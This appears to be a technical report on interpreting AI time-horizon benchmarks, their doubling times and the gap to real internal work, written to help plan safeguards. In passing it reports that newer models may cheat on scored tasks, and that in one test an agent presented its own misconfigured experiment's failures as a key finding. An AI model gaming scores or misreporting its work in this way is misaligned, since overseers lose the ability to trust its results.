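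For this reason, the 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. On the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, 0.8 doublings ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes. But its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, 0.2 doublings behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 32 minutes. In its January note on limitations, METR warns that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, and that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at tasks it rarely solves. A large gap between the two horizons indicates a shallow curve. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, compared with the usual four to six times.

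METR also fitted Opus 4.6's results with eleven other methods. The horizon estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success (0.6 doublings) and about two at 80% (one doubling). Most of these methods gave a lower 50% horizon than the standard method. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. The choice of method mattered less for most other models.

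*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used mathematical programming problems to compare METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves ranked the AI models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. That is reassuring for comparing models, but horizons of the same order of magnitude can still differ by two or three doublings.

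All of these curves fall steadily as tasks get longer, but difficulty may not rise steadily with length. Drew Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, using one flexible curve for all models, and so found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. On all twelve measures they used, their curves predicted results on left-out tasks better than a standard logistic fit did. The difference was largest for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide.

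The flat stretch is therefore mostly a problem for reading the history of the trend. But Fithian warns that tasks longer than those in Time Horizon 1.1 could contain another flat or steep stretch. In a flat one, a small improvement would produce several quick doublings, which a planner might mistake for a surge in ability. Planners can check for this by comparing success rates on tasks of a fixed length, such as four hours. If a model's horizon has doubled but its success rates at several fixed lengths have hardly changed, the doubling represents little progress.

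### Why 95% and 99% horizons are unreliable

Some safeguard decisions depend on success rates far above 50%. For example, a firm might plan to stop reviewing every change once its agent gets 99% of them right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, and any estimate calculated from the horizons it does publish depends heavily on the curve assumed to relate success rate to task length.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple rule. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human work a task contains. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a fixed length, just as a radioactive substance has a half-life. The length of that stretch is the 50% horizon *h*, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

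$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under this rule, the 99% horizon is always about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. The rule fitted METR's first dataset well. But in January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which is more flexible because it has an extra shape parameter. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In February Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

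Here is what different curves imply for GPT-5, if each of them has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Logistic, slope 0.815 | 25 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Logistic, slope 1.11 | 39 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.67 | 25 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 14 seconds |

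The estimates are 0.8 doublings apart at 80%, 1.9 at 95% and 3.2 at 99%. Even the two curves that match both of GPT-5's published horizons differ by a factor of two at 99%. The slope of 0.815 comes from horizons that METR calculated before its March correction, when its curves were slightly too shallow. The slope of 1.11 comes from *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which later refit METR's public data using a method that also differs from METR's in other ways. The slope also matters at low success rates. GPT-5's 10% horizon would be about 17 hours with a slope of 1.11 and 34 hours with a slope of 0.815.

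Measuring a 99% horizon would require very short tasks that are almost free of errors. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent would appear only 99% reliable.

Researchers disagree even about the 80% horizons that METR publishes. Jonas Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they are about ten times (3.3 doublings) too long. Moss's reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. METR's alternative fits mostly made 80% horizons longer, by up to one doubling. Fithian's work gives some reason to doubt a tenfold error. One of its models also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, yet its curves for the strongest AI systems are close to those of a simpler logistic fit.

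### Can the curve show when an agent fails?

If Ord's revised view is right and agents become less likely to fail as they go on, staff could check the early part of a long job carefully and relax later. If mistakes build up instead, staff should check the later part more carefully. In November 2026, Zhao proved that horizon curves like METR's can't show which of these is happening.

The curve is hard to interpret because each point averages over many different tasks. Suppose the agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour, and half are easy, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Across the whole set, the agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to drop from 27% in the first hour to about 6% an hour between hours four and eight, even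 though it never changes within any task. The apparent drop occurs because the agent fails nearly all of the long hard tasks, so its remaining successes come from easy tasks, where its hourly failure rate is low.

Zhao showed that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less. Tasks with failure rates that rise as the work goes on can produce exactly the same curve. A slope of 1 or less means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a ratio anyone can check on METR's chart. In Zhao's analysis, 19 of 20 models on Time Horizon 1.1 had slopes that low.

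Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will tend to pass every attempt at some tasks and fail every attempt at others. In METR's data, Fithian found that all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only length mattered. Zhao used this agreement to separate differences in difficulty between tasks from changes in the chance of failure during a task, and found no evidence that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. For the five strongest models on the first suite, the results suggested that it becomes more likely.

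That finding is tentative. On Time Horizon 1.1, it held for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way. In a separate analysis of only the tasks with measured human times, it held for none of ten models. It also depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Longer tasks might be harder than their human times suggest, even if mistakes don't build up. To find out, researchers would need to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

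Until someone does this, a planner shouldn't use a horizon chart to justify lighter supervision late in a job. The uncertainty also affects estimates of how often inspections will find a problem. The earlier figure of 94%, for an agent with a two-hour horizon and eight hours' worth of work, assumes a constant failure rate, while a logistic curve with a slope of 0.815 gives 76%.

A firm that needs 99% reliability has to test its agent on the job in question. About 300 attempts without a failure would be good evidence, as long as they vary as much as the real work does. Requiring consistent success also shortens the horizon at lower success rates. An analysis that Zhao cites found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all of four attempts is about 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon, or 1.2 doublings.

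### A checklist for reading a new data point

1. Write down the task suite, the success rate and the date of the measurement. Check METR's list of updates for corrections before using the number again.
2. Divide the upper end of the confidence interval by the lower end and convert the result into doublings. If the interval is wider than three doublings, plan with the whole range instead of the central estimate.
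3. Compare the horizon with the longest tasks in the suite. If only a handful are longer, treat the number as a lower bound.
4. Find out how many tasks near the horizon have measured human times. If there are few, test whether the plan still works when the horizon is 1.2 doublings higher or lower.
5. Look for the tester's policy on cheating. If different ways of scoring it move the horizon by more than one doubling, wait for other evidence before delaying a safeguard on the strength of the lowest number.
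6. Divide the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon. If the result is well above six, the curve is unusually shallow, and the 50% horizon may be too high.
7. Don't calculate a 95% or 99% horizon from the published ones.
8. Check whether the model also improved on other benchmarks. A jump that appears on only one task suite may come from a few tasks that happen to suit the model.

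## Estimating how fast the horizon is growing

A planner needs to know the horizon's doubling time as well as its current length. Researchers can measure the doubling time more reliably, but their estimates depend heavily on which years they include. METR's published estimates range from about three to seven months.

### Fitting the line

METR fits its trend to frontier models only, meaning models whose horizon was longer than that of any earlier release. It then finds the straight line that best fits the logarithms of their horizons against their release dates (an ordinary least-squares regression). The line has the form

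$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{D}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon, *d* is the release date in days and *a* sets the height of the line. When *d* increases by *D* days, the right-hand side increases by one and the horizon doubles, so *D* is the doubling time.

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. On Time Horizon 1.1, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled 6.5 times, or once every 151 days on average. METR used all the frontier models it had measured since 2023 and got a doubling time of 131 days.

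METR uses resampling to calculate confidence intervals for both the horizons and the doubling time. Each resample produces a new set of horizons, and METR refits the trend line to that set. The 95% interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, or about a fifth either way. This is much narrower than the interval for a typical horizon, because a resample with easier tasks lengthens every model's horizon but barely changes the line's slope.

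### How the choice of years changes the answer

| Models included | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

All these estimates come from METR's January 2026 update. The two full-period estimates match partly because METR reused the old horizons for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

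On Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling-time estimates of 196 and 89 days both fall outside the interval for 2023 onward. METR's resampling changes the tasks but keeps the same models and years, so a planner can't tell from the interval how much the estimate would change if it covered different models or years.

Estimates from short windows of data show recent changes sooner, but they are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, after several stronger models had come out, METR estimated 109 days for 2024 onward on the same task suite.

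One uncertain measurement can greatly change a growth estimate based on a short period. OpenAI's o3 came out in April 2025 with a horizon of 121 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 295 days later with a horizon of about 12 hours. Those two points give a doubling time of 115 days. But Opus 4.6's confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the doubling time is 212 days at the low end and 59 days at the high end.

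### The November 2026 update

The longer tasks in Time Horizon 2 let METR measure growth beyond the range of the older suites. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1.

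The two suites roughly agree. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 hours takes 1.7 doublings, or just over six months at the new rate. Counting from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, the trend would reach 40 hours in mid-August, three months before the update.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost the same as the estimate for 2024 onward on the first suite and longer than the 89 days on Time Horizon 1.1. The update is better evidence of continued fast growth than of a slowdown, because the previous change of suite moved the estimate for 2023 onward by 34 days without any change in the models. Newsroom America also describes the trend as still exponential, though only for some capabilities, since the models did worse on METR's tests of judgment.

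### Why the slope is sturdier than the level

If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, the trend line would be one doubling higher but have the same slope. This is why ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons changed much more.

A measurement error changes the estimated growth rate only if it affects older and newer models differently. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this and has asked METR for the data. If the testers on the longest tasks were 1.5 times faster than the others, the measurements would miss 0.6 doublings. Correcting the error would shorten the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 from 151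 days to 139. Over a window with only two measured doublings, the same error would make the doubling time 29% too long, and a planner who relied on it would start work on safeguards too late.

A change in the mix of tasks can also change the measured growth rate. The move to Time Horizon 1.1 added 0.8 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The March 2026 correction to the fitting method lowered the measured growth rate, because METR found that it shortened recent models' horizons more than earlier models' horizons. Newer models may also cheat more often, and if METR counts those runs as failures, the measured growth rate will be too low.

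The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes affects the fastest estimates. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so a window that starts in 2024 includes several unusually easy doublings. The 89-day estimate is therefore probably too fast as a guide to growth at longer horizons. But from o3 to Opus 4.6, entirely above the flat stretch, the horizon still doubled every 115 days, much faster than every seven months.

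### Did progress speed up on other measures?

Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures of ability. These were METR's horizon, an index of mathematics results, an index based on WeirdML V2 (a set of machine learning problems), and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch computes from many benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. For each measure, Epoch fitted every curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This resembles a planner's problem because it measures how well a curve predicts later data rather than how well it fits past data.

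Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures. Two separate lines described the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than older models. The result held when Epoch chose models in other ways, including one that stops more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

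WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A planner whose agents do other work has less reason to assume the faster rate.

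*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to this kind of comparison. Nobody has shown that one more point on an AI index always represents the same improvement, the way one more degree does on a temperature scale, so an apparent acceleration may come from the index. This is a serious problem for measuring how fast intelligence is growing, but it is less serious for a threshold stated in hours, because the planner only needs to predict when the measured horizon will reach that number.

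### Reinforcement learning and the limits of compute

Epoch's break coincides with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This training at first used little of the companies' computing power, so they could multiply that amount without a matching rise in total cost. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as their total computing power.

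On this reasoning, some forecasters expected growth to slow during 2026 and return to seven months per doubling in 2027. Models would still stay roughly two years ahead of the old trend, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months make horizons about 116 times longer, compared with 11 times at seven months per doubling.

The November update is evidence against the first part of this forecast, since 3.6 months is much shorter than seven. Continuing to expand total computing power at the recent pace would cost trillions of dollars after about 2030, but this second limit is too far off to help an organization with a safeguard due next year.

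The best evidence for slower growth comes from inside OpenAI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses company data to argue that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The finding is valuable because it is based on real tasks. But four months is barely one doubling at METR's rate, so a small change in the mix of work could hide that doubling.

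### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI systems, horizons could start doubling faster than they do now. The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

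Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will become able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027.

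In a late 2026 entry of *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum user offers a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have got the same boost from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. The user notes that OpenAI's pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up fourfold.

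This account fits the public scores well, and it implies that growth could continue at its present rate without accelerating further. AI research agents may also have contributed, since METR saw internal evidence that the public scores don't include. The horizon trend can't show whether they did, because growth had already reached about twice its long-run rate before anyone credited AI with doing much of the research.

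### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Measuring it requires no tasks or human testers. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast.

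The size of the change depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Dividing the doubling time by a similar number would be wrong, because a sudden fall in loss need not make horizons grow much faster. In earlier models, horizons grew quickly while loss barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5, released between them, had a horizon almost six doublings longer than GPT-4's. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Their horizons were about five minutes and two hours.

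In a December note that Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers report no matching break in the ECI or in METR's own combined index. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

The break may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements in quick succession. Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer published in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives this some support. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less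 clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### Growth that speeds up as horizons lengthen

Even if AI systems don't help with research, later doublings might come faster than earlier ones. Someone who can run a six-month project needs few new skills to run a year-long one, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require several. An agent might eventually have all the skills that long projects need, and its horizon would then grow without limit.

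*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a related reason to think METR's chart understates progress. METR requires the same success rate at every task length, even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. An agent with a 40% success rate on month-long tasks could already be better than the people it competes with. The post estimates that, measured against human success rates, AI would reach human level on METR's kind of software tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 with stronger human testers, so the method depends heavily on good human data.

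Past horizons aren't enough to tell which kind of growth to expect. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. They matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Epoch likewise found that several accelerating curves predicted horizons well, so it couldn't settle on one growth rate.

A shrinking doubling time gives nearly the same forecast as a constant one over the few doublings that most safeguard plans cover. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, four doublings take 12.4 months instead of 14.4. The same assumption makes the horizon infinite after 36 months, so a planner looking three years ahead shouldn't rely on any fixed doubling time.

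### Choosing the doubling times to carry forward

1. For the central case, use the newest estimate that matches the threshold's field and success rate. For 50% horizons in software, that is 3.6 months. For 80% horizons, AISI's figures are 4.2 months in software and 4.7 in hacking, though newer models have already beaten the hacking trend.
2. For the fast case, use the shortest published estimate whose window contains at least four doublings, so that one bad measurement can't dominate it. In software this is currently 89 days, or about three months. If the harm would be severe or impossible to undo, use half the central doubling time instead (1.8 months in software), in case AI-assisted research doubles the pace.
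3. Add a slow case of seven months only if building the safeguard early would be expensive. It shows how long the safeguard might sit unused, and it is a poor reason to start later, because no estimate from recent models is that slow.

The starting horizon should ideally come from the same task suite as the doubling time. GPT-5's horizon differs by 0.6 doublings between the first two suites, which would move a threshold date by about two months at 3.6 months per doubling.

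## Adjusting a benchmark horizon to an organization's own work

The horizons and doubling times described so far come from test suites, and agents usually do worse on an organization's own work. An organization can allow for this by estimating an internal horizon, the task horizon for work its own staff would give to agents. If the internal horizon is much shorter than the published one, some safeguards can wait longer than the benchmark suggests.

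The gap between a benchmark horizon and performance on an organization's own work can be large. On METR's newest suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week. But in October 2026, without human intervention, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them.

### Why benchmark tasks are easier

METR's tasks are self-contained, a computer scores them, and they require no knowledge of a particular organization. METR's original paper also lists less obvious differences from real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few of them limit the agent's resources. A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. By contrast, when someone fixes a bug in a live online shop,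 colleagues are editing the same code and one wrong command can stop all sales.

METR broke these differences down into 16 features and used them to score how messy each task was. None of the models it tested for the paper in early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Today's models are much stronger, so that figure is out of date, but it shows that a suite's average score can hide weak results on its most realistic tasks.

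Automatic scoring also makes agents look more useful than they are. Code can pass every test and still be too badly documented to accept. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

How long a task takes a person depends on how well they know the organization's work. METR gave some problems from its own code to its outside testers and to the engineers who maintain that code, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes. METR's human times are reasonable for a newcomer, though Witkin concludes that they are badly inflated. A firm that measures tasks by its own employees' time will get a horizon several times shorter, even if the agent does equally well on both sets of tasks.

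### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI first published internal success rates in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

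In November, OpenAI used an updated method to estimate how often agents succeed with no intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results, which are in the first two rows below. The last two rows give rough horizons, calculated by drawing METR's logistic curve through the middle of each time band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
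|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon is more reliable than the 80% horizon because it lies close to the measured bands. The 80% horizon lies far below them, so it depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would barely have changed, but the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time would have been under 8 months instead of 19.

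Success also varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code to run and serve finished models. An organization with a similar spread needs a separate horizon for each major kind of work, because an average would not describe work at either end of the range well.

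A planner also has to decide whether to count tasks that needed help. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed an intervention in October, an unassisted rate of 35% would mean that agents and people together completed over 70% of them. The unassisted rate is the right one for deciding whether an agent can work overnight unsupervised. The combined rate is more relevant to misuse, since a criminal can steer an agent just as a researcher can.

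Less evidence is available for Google. Naam's comparison of benchmark estimates with data from the Gemini 4 Argon model card implies an internal 80% horizon of about nine minutes. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved.

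### Tests of whole jobs and of judgment

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

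One failure shows why partial scores can mislead. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To catch the mistake, a careful reviewer would have to check how the experiment was set up, which takes much of the time delegation was meant to save. When Hong later tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none of them met Epoch's standard either.

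A test on research with no clear right answer gave similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars to spend on AI services. It concludes that agents can make progress where success is easy to verify, but can't yet do more open-ended research.

Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks to METR's November update for the same reason. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, however, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings aren't measured in hours, so a planner can't calculate a doubling time from them, and METR's Matt Putz expects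 trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Naam's case that the gap is large and growing

Naam is the strongest critic of using benchmark horizons to predict real work. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, benchmark horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Each gap is about five doublings.

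When Naam instead uses the estimated September 1 benchmark frontier of 26.7 hours, the ratios rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to the 13 to 16 minutes implied by the success rates above.

Naam also infers from the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon that the gap is widening. If so, the published doubling time is too short for real work, and a planner who uses it will expect agents to take over long projects much too soon.

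Critics have made several replies, and each affects a different part of this argument.

#### The benchmark figures are reconstructions

The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison come from converting ECI scores into task lengths, not from measurements by METR. The older METR suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could use it to check the conversion for a figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success.

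A rough check suggests 26.7 hours is too long. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. The 50% horizon on METR's newest suite is only about 40 hours. The ratio of 133 is therefore probably too high by a factor of about three or four.

The ratio of 33 is more plausible. If it is based on the same internal figure of 12 minutes, the corresponding benchmark horizon is 6.6 hours at 80% success, or roughly 26 to 40 hours at 50%, which fits METR's result.

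The gap also remains without any reconstruction. At 50% success, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data. Much of this gap may come from whose working time the estimates are based on. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the 5-to-18-fold speed advantage that METR found among its own engineers could explain most or all of the gap.

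#### Staff change what they delegate

As agents improve, people give them harder work. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as 2026 went on. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a three-hour task in October may be harder than a three-hour task in March. Success rates would then understate how much the agents had improved, and the gap between the benchmark and the organization's own work would appear to grow when it hadn't.

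A change in the mix of work can also have the opposite effect. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If those rates stay the same but monitoring grows from a fifth of delegated work to two fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%. OpenAI's researchers greatly increased their use of agents for monitoring between January and August. OpenAI cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in capability, according to EconoTimes.

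This reply weakens Naam's claim about growth, because nobody knows which effect was larger. It hardly weakens the claim that the gap is large today.

#### Some tasks are impossible

Real requests sometimes contradict themselves, depend on data that doesn't exist, or call for an experiment that can't work. A skilled person would fail at these too, but the agent's failures on them still count against it.

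Even a few impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon considerably. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and the slope of 0.815 used earlier for GPT-5 has an 80% horizon of 44 minutes on possible tasks alone. If 10% of all requests are impossible, the agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon drops to 19 minutes. If 20% are impossible, the agent would have to complete every remaining task to reach 80%, so improvements in the model would never produce a measurable 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, falling from four hours to about three when 10% of requests are impossible.

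As long as the share of impossible tasks stays the same and below 20%, they shorten the 80% horizon by a constant factor. They can therefore explain part of the gap at 80%, but not why it would grow.

#### Anthropic may be ahead

Naam's internal data cover OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, whose agents may do better on real work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and "leading" a task means doing most of it under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's unassisted success rates. In Epoch's October test, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same average score, which is some evidence against a large lead for Anthropic.

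### A constant gap or a growing one

How the ratio changes matters more for timing a safeguard than how large it is now. If benchmark horizons are always 16 times internal ones, both double at the same rate, and the internal horizon reaches any given length four doublings later. The planner can then keep the benchmark's doubling time and add a fixed delay.

If the ratio keeps growing, the internal horizon has a longer doubling time of its own. When *D* is the benchmark's doubling time and *G* is the time in which the ratio doubles, the internal doubling time is

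$$D_{\text{internal}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{G}}$$

For example, if the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and its ratio to the internal horizon doubles every 7.2 months, the internal horizon doubles only every 7.2 months. A fixed delay can't correct the forecast, because the error grows the further ahead the planner looks.

OpenAI's results don't show which case applies. At 50% success, the implied internal horizon doubled every five months, while the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6, so the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the internal one grew by a factor of about 1.5 between March and October. Harder delegated tasks could easily explain that increase. The implied 80% horizon grew much more slowly, but changing one success rate by two percentage points would remove most of the difference.

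METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, even though the horizons differed greatly in length, which is some evidence for a constant ratio. Witkin gives a reason to expect the ratio to grow. Expertise may save little time on very short tasks but a lot on long ones, so replacing METR's testers with experts would shorten the longest tasks most and make growth look slower.

An organization without its own data should assume a constant ratio. If it assumes a growing ratio, it will schedule the safeguard for a later date, and if the ratio doesn't grow, agents will reach the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

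### How to measure an internal horizon

1. Draw a random sample of tasks from the organization's normal list of work before anyone decides which ones to give to an agent. Include tasks that staff would have kept for themselves, and run those in a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. This prevents changes in what people delegate from looking like changes in the agents.
2. Ask two people who know the work to estimate how long each task would take a competent colleague. They should write down their estimates before the agent starts, without knowing which agent will do the task, because someone who has watched an agent finish in five minutes will tend to guess too low. Time real people on some of the tasks to see how accurate the estimates are.
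3. Record whether those times assume someone who knows the project or a newcomer. To compare the result with METR's horizons, also time a few newcomers, since the difference can be more than tenfold.
4. Score each task by whether its usual reviewer accepts the work, preferably without knowing that an agent did it. Keep separate counts for work accepted unchanged, work accepted after human help and work rejected. Check again a few weeks later for accepted work that somebody had to undo.
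5. Give a sample of the failed tasks to a skilled employee. If that person can't complete a task either, mark it as impossible, and calculate the horizon both with and without such tasks.
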